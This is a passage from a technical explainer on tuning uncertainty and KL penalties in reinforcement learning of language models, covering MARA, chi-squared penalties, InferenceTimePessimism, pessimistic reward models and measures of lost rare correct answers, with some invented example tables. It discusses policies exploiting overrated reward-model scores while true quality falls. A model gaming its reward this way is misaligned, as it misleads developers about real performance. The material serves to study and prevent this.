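In their log of an earlier run, a narrowing range of rewards was a useful warning sign. In the first 80 steps, the rewards in a batch of eight posts ranged from 0.21 to 0.48. Between steps 80 and 100 they ranged only from 0.35 to 0.38, and after that all eight posts were identical. Identical posts get identical rewards, which give a method like GRPO nothing to reinforce, so the policy stops changing.

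### How to tune $\lambda$

The evidence doesn't support any universal value, so a developer has to find one by experiment:

1. **Put the quantities on a known scale.** Divide the scores and the uncertainties by their standard deviations on a fixed set of answers. Repeat this after retraining the reward models, because noisier labels can raise the variance. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, ensembles trained on noisy labels disagreed much more from the start.
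2. **Find the range that matters.** For pairs of answers to the same prompt, compute the $\lambda$ at which their order flips, as in the three-answer example. If most flips happen between 0.3 and 3, values outside that range will add little.
3. **Sweep $\lambda$ in best-of-N.** One set of scored samples serves every value, so this is cheap. Include $\lambda=0$ and selection by lowest uncertainty alone. Yu and colleagues judged such a sweep by true accuracy and found the best result at a strong but finite penalty.
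4. **Confirm the choice in training.** In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N, but the policies trained against two of them quickly degraded. Training runs also need their full length, since Yan and colleagues' worst-case runs lagged after 200 steps and had caught up by 800.

At each value of $\lambda$, the developer should measure true quality with an exact checker, new human ratings or a judge trained on different data. The evaluator's adjusted score won't work, because it changes with $\lambda$ even if the answers stay the same. Disagreement within the ensemble isn't independent evidence either. In Coste and colleagues' training runs with noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule and only 20% under the variance rule, but the variance rule directly rewards low disagreement.

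These signs help to tell which way to move:

| What to watch | $\lambda$ is too low | $\lambda$ is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | The evaluator's score rises while true quality falls | True quality levels off early, below what a smaller $\lambda$ reaches |
| Larger N in best-of-N | Accuracy peaks and then falls | Accuracy stays flat although more samples contain a correct answer |
| Selected answers | Many have high scores and high uncertainty | Nearly the same ones as when selecting by lowest uncertainty |
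| Rewards within a batch | Still vary, but no longer track true quality | Become nearly identical, as do the answers |

The most direct check is to look at the prompts where a change in $\lambda$ changes the selected answer. Here is an invented result for 1,000 prompts:

| Change in $\lambda$ | Wrong answer replaced by a right one | Right answer replaced by a wrong one | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80 | 30 | +50 |
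| 0.5 to 1 | 35 | 30 | +5 |
| 1 to 2 | 15 | 40 | −25 |

Overall accuracy is highest at $\lambda=1$, but raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 gained 35 right answers and lost 30, a net gain of only five. If the 30 lost answers are mostly unusual solutions to hard problems, 0.5 is the better setting. If every value in the sweep loses many right answers, tuning $\lambda$ won't help, because the estimator assigns similar uncertainty to right and wrong answers.

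## Setting the pull toward the reference model

During training, the KL penalty applies to a novel answer in addition to any uncertainty penalty. The KL penalty doesn't depend on how sure the evaluator is, so it applies even to a novel answer that an exact checker has confirmed. Its effect is easier to predict than λ's, because the objective has an exact solution for each answer's probability at a given β.

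### The policy that the KL penalty aims for

For a single prompt, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short route to the solution:

1. Define a target policy that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward, with a constant $Z$ that makes the probabilities add up to one:

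$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $\hat r(y)=\beta\log[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]+\beta\log Z$.
3. Put this into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

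$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Training with a KL penalty therefore moves the policy toward a fixed target, whatever the algorithm.

Dividing the target probabilities of two answers removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2))/\beta}$$

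GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to argue, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that training often loses variety because a narrow policy maximizes the objective, not because the optimization fails.

Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.20 and 0.002, and an exact checker gives both a reward of 1. Because the rewards are equal, the exponential equals 1. The ratio of the answers' probabilities therefore stays at 100 to 1 for every β, however weak the KL penalty is.

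The rare answer still keeps some probability. If all other answers are wrong and get a reward of 0, then at β = 0.1 the target gives the common correct answer a probability of about 99% and the rare one about 0.99%. The rare one is five times as likely as it was in the reference model, because it gains some of the probability that the wrong answers lose. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a collapse because they want all high-reward answers to have high probability, but it is a good result for someone who mainly wants to avoid losing novel correct answers.

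Reward models cause a different problem, because they rarely give two good answers exactly the same score. If the scores differ by 0.1 for a trivial reason, such as formatting, the exponential turns that difference into a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the factor is about $2.7\times10^{43}$, so the model would practically never give the lower-scoring answer.

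A rare answer draws level with a common one when its extra reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between their reference probabilities. For a ratio of 100 to 1, that logarithm is 4.6:

| β | Extra reward the rare answer needs to draw level | Factor produced by a reward gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0046 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ |

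GX-Chen and colleagues checked this condition in a small simulation where one group of answers had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer group had a reward of 1. The formula predicted a crossover at β ≈ 0.13, and the optimized policy did switch from favoring the common group to favoring the rarer one as β fell from 0.15 to 0.10.

A smaller β therefore helps a novel correct answer only if the evaluator scores it higher than the familiar ones, and it helps an overrated wrong answer in the same way. It also makes an uncertainty penalty harsher, because the penalty is also divided by β. In the earlier three-answer example, the penalty at λ = 1.5 made the novel correct answer about 11 times less likely relative to the familiar one at β = 0.1, and would make it about 135,000 times less likely at β = 0.02. A developer who lowers β to give novel answers more room should also retune λ.

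### Raising the reward of rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers draw level. In each batch, it works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ above which an answer counts as good. With a reward model, this can be a high percentile of the batch's scores.
2. Among the good answers, pick the one that the reference model finds most likely. This is the anchor, $z$.
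3. Replace the reward of every good answer $y$ with

$$\hat r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

4. Leave all other rewards as they are and train as usual.

In the example with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.002, the common answer is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The rare answer's reward rises to 1.46 at β = 0.1, so both answers have the same probability under the target.

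GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model also preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on user requests against a reward model, and tested it on creative questions with a different reward model. RLOO is a standard training method similar to GRPO. The two MARA versions use different directions of the KL divergence.

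| Method | Training reward | Reward from the other model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the second reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds, so only the reversed version is convincingly ahead of RLOO. Neither version improved on RLOO in a measure of variety in meaning.

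In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% more unique molecules above the lower of two quality thresholds and 11% to 12% more above the higher one. The molecules were not more structurally diverse overall. On one task, the number of clearly different structural groups above the lower threshold fell from 67 to 59, though this number varied widely between runs.

MARA gives a bonus for rarity, which makes it nearly the opposite of an uncertainty penalty. If a reward model wrongly puts a bad answer above the threshold and that answer is 10,000 times rarer than the anchor, MARA adds 0.92 to its reward at β = 0.1. MARA is much safer with an exact checker. It also equalizes the probabilities of individual texts rather than methods, so a method with a thousand possible wordings gets a hundred times the probability of one with ten.

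### A penalty that limits how far rare answers rise

A chi-squared penalty measures the distance from the reference model differently:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

Squaring the ratio makes large increases very expensive. Raising an answer from 0.2% to 20% adds 9.8 to this divergence but only 0.74 to the KL divergence, if the other answers shrink in proportion. With strength $\gamma$, the best policy is

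$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\frac{\hat r(y)-t}{\gamma}\right\}$$

where the threshold $t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold, instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than $1+1/\gamma$ times as likely as it was in the reference model. The limit under a KL penalty is $e^{1/\beta}$. At a strength of 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

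The table shows what happens to an answer with a reference probability of 0.2% if it has a reward of 1 and every other answer has a reward of 0.

| Strength (β or γ) | Probability with KL penalty | Probability with chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | Nearly 100% | 20% |
| 0.002 | Nearly 100% | 100% |

If the reward model is wrong about this answer, the KL penalty at 0.1 fails almost completely, while the chi-squared penalty limits the damage. But if the answer is the only correct one, the chi-squared penalty at 0.1 withholds it 98% of the time. The two penalties need very different strengths, so a developer can't reuse a value chosen for one with the other.

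Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply this penalty when selecting among samples, without training the policy. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, has four steps:

1. Draw N answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the threshold $t$ for which the average of $\max\{0,(\hat r-t)/\gamma\}$ over the samples is 1.
3. Go through samples one at a time and accept each with probability $(\hat r-t)/(R_{\max}-t)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. Never accept an answer that scores below $t$.
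4. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one more sample without any selection.

Suppose that of ten sampled answers, one scores 1.0, one scores 0.9, three score 0.6 and five score 0.2. With γ = 0.1 and a maximum reward of 1, the threshold is 0.54. If later draws come from the same mix, the method returns the top answer 46% of the time, the second-best 36% and each of the 0.6 answers 6%. Best-of-N would always return the top answer.

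The difference matters most when N is large. If the reward model wrongly gives one answer in 10,000 the highest score, best-of-N with a large enough N will almost always return that answer. InferenceTimePessimism raises the answer's probability to at most about 0.11% at γ = 0.1. Drawing more samples only brings the method's output distribution closer to the chi-squared policy. The number of samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\gamma$, whereas sampling from the KL target in the same way would require a number that grows like $e^{1/\beta}$.

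### What the guarantee is worth for a rare answer

Huang and colleagues' analysis uses two quantities. One is the reward model's mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, averaged over answers from the reference model. The other is the coverage of a policy $\pi$ that the developer would like to match:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

A high value of $C$ means the reference model covers the desired answers poorly. If a policy always gives the same answer, and the reference model gives that answer with probability $p$, then $C$ is $1/p$.

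They prove that for any selection method and any $C$ of at least 16, some combination of true rewards and reward model leads to a shortfall of at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

For InferenceTimePessimism, they prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}+\gamma\,C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\gamma}$$

The second term is the loss from excess caution and the third is the loss from overoptimization. Setting $\gamma=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ makes all three terms equal, so the bound matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant factor, and the method is optimal in this sense.

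The table applies both bounds to a single desired answer, with rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05. It sets the guarantee equal to $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which makes the guarantee look tighter than it is, because the full bound has three terms of this size.

| Reference probability of the answer | Coverage $C$ | Guaranteed shortfall at most | No method can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|---|
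| 0.20 | 5 | 0.11 | (bound needs $C\ge16$) |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 1.12 | 0.28 |

The guarantee adds no information for the rarest answer, because the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway. In the worst case, at least 0.28 of the possible loss is unavoidable, and the theory doesn't settle how much of the rest a better method could avoid.

An answer that makes up 0.2% of the reference model's output adds at most 0.002 to the mean squared error, even if the reward model is off by a full point. An average error of 0.05 allows a mean squared error of 0.0025, so the reward model could be completely wrong about this answer and still stay within that limit. More generally, an average error of $\varepsilon$ measured on ordinary samples doesn't limit how wrong the reward model can be about any answer with a reference probability below $\varepsilon^2$.

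These are worst-case results, and a reward model may still judge a particular rare answer well. But the developer can't tell this from the average error, and would have to test the reward model on rare answers.

The best value of γ also depends on how rare the desired answer is. It is 0.022 when the reference model gives that answer with probability 0.20, and 0.0022 when the probability is 0.002. If a developer uses the smaller value everywhere, the overoptimization term alone reaches 1.12, and the guarantee becomes empty for the common answer as well. The best N for Best-of-N varies in the same way. Huang and colleagues show that Best-of-N does nearly as well as their method when the goal is a single answer and N suits the prompt. Here that requires roughly 15 samples for the common answer and 1,500 for the rare one. The practical advantage of InferenceTimePessimism is that extra samples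 do no harm once γ is fixed.

### Whether InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative

Yu and colleagues had this method in mind when they objected to constraints on the whole distribution. They say it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. The formula supports this, since an answer's multiplier depends only on its score. Adam Block co-wrote both papers, so the criticism doesn't come from a rival group.

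Huang and colleagues' experiments show when the caution is excessive. They compared their method with best-of-N at a budget of 8,192 samples, using the best γ they found for their method. Each figure below is the relative change in accuracy from the reference model, here Mistral-7B. The MMLU questions cover college mathematics and chemistry.

| Task | Smallest reward model: InferenceTimePessimism | Smallest: best-of-N | Largest reward model: InferenceTimePessimism | Largest: best-of-N |
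|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +4% | −12% | +53% | +64% |
| MMLU | +1% | −2% | +25% | +22% |
| MATH | +10% | −20% | +91% | +102% |

With the smallest reward model, InferenceTimePessimism beat best-of-N in ten of the 11 combinations of reference model and task and tied in the other. With the largest reward model, best-of-N was ahead in seven. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, but the GSM8K difference in the table is not.

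So the criticism is fair when the reward model stays accurate on the answers it scores highest. When the reward model is weak, the same caution prevents a real loss. The gap on GSM8K may also be partly due to tuning. The method should turn into best-of-N as γ approaches zero, so a wider search over small values of γ would probably have narrowed the gap.

### Making the reward model pessimistic instead

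Some researchers argue that the pull toward the reference model is the wrong safeguard altogether. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, claim that a sufficiently pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary. Their method, PET, trains one as follows:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the preference data.
2. For each prompt in a batch, sample several answers and take the one that the reward model scores highest.
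3. Adjust the reward model to lower the scores of these winners relative to the reference policy's answers, while still predicting the preference data well. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
4. Optimize the policy against the finished reward model, with no KL penalty.

The preference data is meant to keep step 3 from lowering the score of an answer that deserves it. If nothing in the data supports a high score, step 3 can lower it without worsening the fit to the data.

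For Reddit posts, summaries chosen by best-of-N selection beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with PET. A policy trained against the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty moved far from the data, yet performed about as well as or better than several leading methods. This is good evidence that a large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself and that a KL penalty can exclude good policies.

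This is weaker evidence that novel answers are no longer at a disadvantage. If a correct answer is novel and the dataset has no similar preferences, step 3 can lower its score without fitting the preference data any worse. The theoretical guarantee also covers only policies that the dataset covers. PET thus moves the pessimism from the policy to the reward model, and a summarization task, where many familiar summaries are acceptable, wouldn't reveal the loss of a rare correct solution.

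The KL penalty is the only term in the objective that favors variety. Without it, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, and an equally good answer that scores 0.01 lower gets no probability.

### When the KL penalty protects variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents complete collapse, meaning that the best policy gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. This follows directly from the exponential formula, but the guarantee is weak, since even a probability of $10^{-43}$ satisfies it.

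Experiments give a better idea of how much protection to expect. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an exact checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They built a benchmark of five kinds of problem, such as coloring a graph or reaching a number by arithmetic, where each problem has several correct solutions. The checker also identifies which solution an answer uses, so a reworded solution doesn't count as a new one.

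Their measure is pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$, then

$$\mathrm{PCMD}=1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

PCMD is 0 if every correct answer uses the same solution and 0.5 if two solutions are equally common. The formula doesn't include accuracy, but estimating PCMD for a problem requires at least two correct answers. PCMD measures the loss of variety much better than the loss of rare solutions. In the example with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.002, it is only 0.02, and losing the rare solution entirely would lower it to 0.

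Training usually reduced variety. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, PCMD fell in 14 of 15 combinations of training method and problem type. Before training, the model could solve 73 of 128 programming test problems in more than one way. After one kind of training, it could do so for only 22. Large commercial models also showed little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly in all 1,024 attempts at a set of graph problems, but 95% of pairs of answers used the same coloring. The study did not observe how that model was trained, so the result doesn't show what caused the lack of variety.

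To test the KL penalty, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with β between 0.001 and 0.3. At 0.3, the strongest penalty, the results differed sharply between two tasks. PantryPlan asks for a combination of ingredients that meets nutritional limits, and MathIR asks for a sequence of operations that solves an equation. The table compares this penalty with no penalty and with replay, the researchers' own method. Replay stores one example of each correct solution found during training and keeps training on all of them equally. The pass@8 figures without a penalty come from only two runs.

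| Task | Training | PCMD | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | No KL penalty | 0.00 | 53% |
| PantryPlan | β = 0.3 | 0.93 | 83% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.56 | 80% |
| MathIR | No KL penalty | 0.00 | 46% |
| MathIR | β = 0.3 | 0.10 | 21% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.04 | 82% |

On PantryPlan, the strong penalty preserved variety and gave the highest accuracy. The starting model already had a PCMD of 0.91, so staying close to it kept many correct solutions. On MathIR, the same penalty cut accuracy by more than half compared with training without it, and added little variety.

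The exponential formula may explain this. With rewards of 0 and 1, training with a KL penalty of 0.3 can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most $e^{1/0.3}\approx28$. A reference model that is right in 30% of its attempts can reach 92%. One that is right once in 1,000 attempts can reach only 2.7%, which gives it about a 20% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts. The MathIR result would fit a starting point that low. A strong KL penalty therefore works well when the reference model is already fairly accurate and varied, and badly when training has to teach something the reference model can hardly do.

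Without a KL penalty, the loss of variety must come from how training proceeds, because the formula doesn't explain it. If all correct answers have the same reward, the KL target leaves their relative shares unchanged, so its PCMD equals the reference model's at every β. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't favor any correct answer over another. D'Aliberti and colleagues explain the loss as a feedback loop. A solution that starts out slightly more common appears in more samples, so it is reinforced more often and becomes more common still, while a rare one eventually stops appearing. GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 probably shows some of this too, because a fixed ratio between the two can't account for a run that settles on the less likely number.

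*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and argues that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it, so it needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. A success that occurs 1% of the time then counts 50 times as much as one that occurs 50% of the time, which breaks the loop. The KL penalty then only has to set how close the policy stays to the reference model. Like MARA, this method makes errors in scoring rare answers more harmful, so it depends on reliable rewards.

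### Other ways to measure the distance

Swapping the two models in the KL divergence gives the forward KL penalty, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. It averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's, so it becomes very large if the policy drops something that the reference model produces. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its best policy:

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\beta}{\Lambda-\hat r(y)}$$

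where the constant $\Lambda$ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. It follows that with rewards between 0 and 1, every answer keeps at least a share $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of its reference probability. The three penalties can then be compared at a strength of 0.1:

| Penalty | Most an answer's probability can grow | Least an answer can keep |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 22,000 times | 0.005% of its reference probability |
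| Forward KL | No fixed limit | 9% |
| Chi-squared | 11 times | Nothing |

Forward KL protects best against losing a novel correct answer that the evaluator underrates, but it does little to stop a wrong answer that the evaluator overrates. In the earlier table, it allows the only answer with a reward of 1 to rise from a reference probability of 0.2% to 90%. The chi-squared penalty limits how far overrated answers can rise, but it can reduce the probability of low-scoring answers to zero, even when they are correct.

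None of the three helps a rare answer overtake a common one with the same reward, because each multiplier depends only on the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore warn against choosing forward KL because of its reputation for covering all good answers. They also note that some implementations, including GRPO's, may have estimated forward KL by mistake instead of the ordinary kind, so developers should check which one their code computes.

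Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, consider the type of divergence a neglected remedy for a common pattern in RLVR, where single-attempt accuracy improves but pass@k gets worse. This is plausible because forward KL limits how rare a solution can become. At β = 0.1, a solution that the reference model finds once in 500 attempts would still appear at least once in about 5,500, whereas ordinary KL could make it 22,000 times rarer than in the reference model.

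### Finding a workable β

The condition for drawing level also gives a way to choose β for the ordinary KL penalty. A developer needs a set of prompts with known correct answers, a large sample from the reference model and the evaluator's scores. For a rare answer and a common answer to the same prompt, the crossover is at

$$\beta=\frac{\hat r_{\text{rare}}-\hat r_{\text{common}}}{\log(p_{\text{common}}/p_{\text{rare}})}$$

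When β is below this crossover value, the target gives the rare answer more probability than the common one. The developer wants β below the crossover when the rare answer is correct and the common one is a mistake, and above it when the rare answer is a mistake that scores too high.

Suppose a rare correct answer scores 0.3 higher than a common mistake that is 100 times as likely under the reference model. The crossover is 0.065, so the correct answer becomes more likely than the mistake when β is below that. On another prompt, an overrated wrong answer scores 0.5 higher than a correct one that is 10,000 times as likely. This crossover is 0.054, and β must stay above it to keep the wrong answer less likely. Any β between 0.054 and 0.065 therefore handles both prompts. If the wrong answer's lead were 0.8, its crossover would be 0.087, and no β would work for both. The developer would then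 have to improve the evaluator or collect labels for the rare answers. With an exact checker there are no overrated answers, so the lower limit on β disappears.

If the rare correct answer scores no higher than the common mistake, the crossover is zero or negative, and no positive β can make the correct answer more likely than the mistake. Weakening the KL penalty then only lets the model move further toward answers the evaluator overrates.

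β has the same units as the reward, so if a new reward model gives scores that are twice as spread out, β must double to keep the same target. The probabilities in the calculation should be those of methods or final answers, not exact texts, because a longer text is less likely simply for being longer. Even then, the crossover describes only the target policy. A short training run may stop well before reaching it, and the feedback loop that d'Aliberti and colleagues describe can remove a rare answer that the target would have kept.

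## Measuring whether novel correct answers have been lost

A developer who tunes $\lambda$ by average accuracy can lose most of the novel correct answers without noticing. Here is an invented result for 1,000 answers from the same system, with and without an uncertainty penalty:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right | 600 | 780 |
| Novel, right | 60 | 10 |
| Novel, wrong | 240 | 40 |
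| Familiar, wrong | 100 | 170 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 79% |
| Share of novel answers that are right | 20% | 20% |

Accuracy rises by 13 points, but the penalty removes five-sixths of the novel correct answers. It also removes five-sixths of the novel wrong answers, so it does not separate right from wrong among novel answers. The accuracy gain comes from replacing 250 novel answers, 20% of them right, with 250 familiar ones, 72% of them right.

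Losing 50 correct answers in exchange for higher accuracy is a bad trade if those answers were the only solutions to hard problems and the gain came from easier problems that a second attempt might have solved anyway.

### What pass@k detects

The usual measure of such losses is pass@k. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice, developers draw $n\ge k$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

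$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose only one unusual method solves a problem, and the reference model uses it in 0.2% of its attempts, so pass@256 is 40%. If training cuts the rate to 0.02%, pass@256 falls to 5%, while accuracy on that problem falls by only 0.18 percentage points. But if a common method also solves the problem 30% of the time, pass@256 stays at practically 100% even if the unusual method disappears.

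Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by examining the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, 24 of the 25 such problems that the base model solved had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. On the harder AIME 2024, five of six did, excluding one unclear case. Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where an answer has to pass many tests.

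A pass-or-fail score also ignores quality. Li, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Mode Collapse*, 2026) used optimization problems, such as finding a short route, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal. They separately report how often a model finds a valid solution and how good its solutions are compared with a conventional solver's. On one group of problems, Gemini 3.0 Flash found valid solutions 89% of the time but scored 52% for quality. If a penalty removed the unusual good solutions and left the ordinary valid ones, pass@k wouldn't change.

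### Counting solutions and tracking rare ones

To see whether a policy has lost a method, a developer has to know which method each answer uses. D'Aliberti and colleagues' benchmark has a checker that identifies the method. Their PCMD measure gives little weight to rare solutions, so a count of the distinct correct solutions in a fixed number of samples is more useful here. If the problem is small enough to list every valid answer, the developer can calculate the share of them that the policy finds, called the recovery rate.

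Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, distinguish two kinds of diversity. Functional diversity is how quickly extra samples solve new problems, as reflected in the slope of the pass@k curve. Semantic diversity is how many different strategies the answers use. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to find paths through graphs in which several chains of nodes led to a target. Each chain had its own theme, such as birds or fruits, so they could count strategies by counting themes. In the training graphs, some correct paths had 11 nodes and others had 15, which created an incentive to rely on the easy ones.

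The researchers compared GRPO with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen a correct answer guides the training. On larger graphs, self-distillation had the best single-attempt accuracy, but its pass@k hardly rose with more samples. It also used the fewest themes. It solved nothing on a further set of graphs from which the researchers had removed some valid paths, a failure that was not evident from its good average accuracy.

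Counts of strategies can also mislead when they include wrong answers. Nicolicioiu and colleagues counted every theme that appeared in 64 answers, including any wrong ones, so a policy that produces many different chains without reaching the target would score well. A measure of lost correct answers should count only the themes that appear in correct answers.

The most direct measure is recall of rare correct answers. A developer samples the reference model heavily, keeps the correct solutions that it gives in less than, say, 1% of attempts, and checks what share of them the trained policy still produces. Some will be missing by chance, since a solution with a true rate of 0.2% will be absent from a new set of 256 samples 60% of the time even if the model hasn't changed. To control for this, the developer samples the reference model a second time and compares the trained policy's recall with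 that of the second sample. Recall can't show gains, because it only covers solutions already found in the reference model's samples.

### When there is no exact checker

A checker can't cover essays, stories and advice, so human ratings of originality may be the only option for them. But an original answer may not be good, and readers may find an answer ordinary even if the model rarely gives it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier findings that originality depends more on the prompt than on the model, and that the gap between people and models varies by task. Raters should therefore compare answers to the same prompts at different values of $\lambda$, without knowing which value was used for each, and should judge quality separately.

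Automatic similarity scores take less work. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times per model. They converted the answers to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and compared them. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

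These numbers need a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs also exceeded 0.8. So a high score partly reflects a shared topic and format. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but neither study collected answers from people for comparison.

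Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the best-known example, in which answers to a request for a metaphor about time appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver." In their own sample of 750 answers, 80.5% used the river, and the rest used many other images. An average doesn't show whether a policy still gives many rare answers alongside a dominant one or has lost the rare ones, so someone testing $\lambda$ should label the idea in each answer and count the rare ideas. The natural baseline is the same policy trained at $\lambda=0$.

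### Lost variety without an uncertainty penalty

Comparing the trained policy with the reference model is not enough to show that the uncertainty penalty made answers less varied, because ordinary training also does this. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) showed this effect in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, then applied RLHF with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$ and no uncertainty penalty. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries and measured how much these differed in wording, meaning and logical content.

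After RLHF, summaries of a single post varied much less in wording and meaning than before, but about as much in logical content. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Best-of-16 selection with the same kind of reward model didn't make summaries of different posts more alike in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain that part of the loss. In initial tests on general instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful differences, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

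Kirk and colleagues then raised $\beta$, expecting more variety and lower quality. Quality fell, but so did the variety of answers to a single input. Under the KL target, a large $\beta$ should instead increase variety by bringing the policy close to the reference model. The most likely explanation is that the training run didn't reach its target. Given these results and the mixed results of d'Aliberti and colleagues, a developer can't assume that a stronger KL penalty will restore lost answers.

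### Preference data that favor typical text

One possible cause is the preference data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar, predictable text and that this typicality bias passes into the reward model. They write the learned reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

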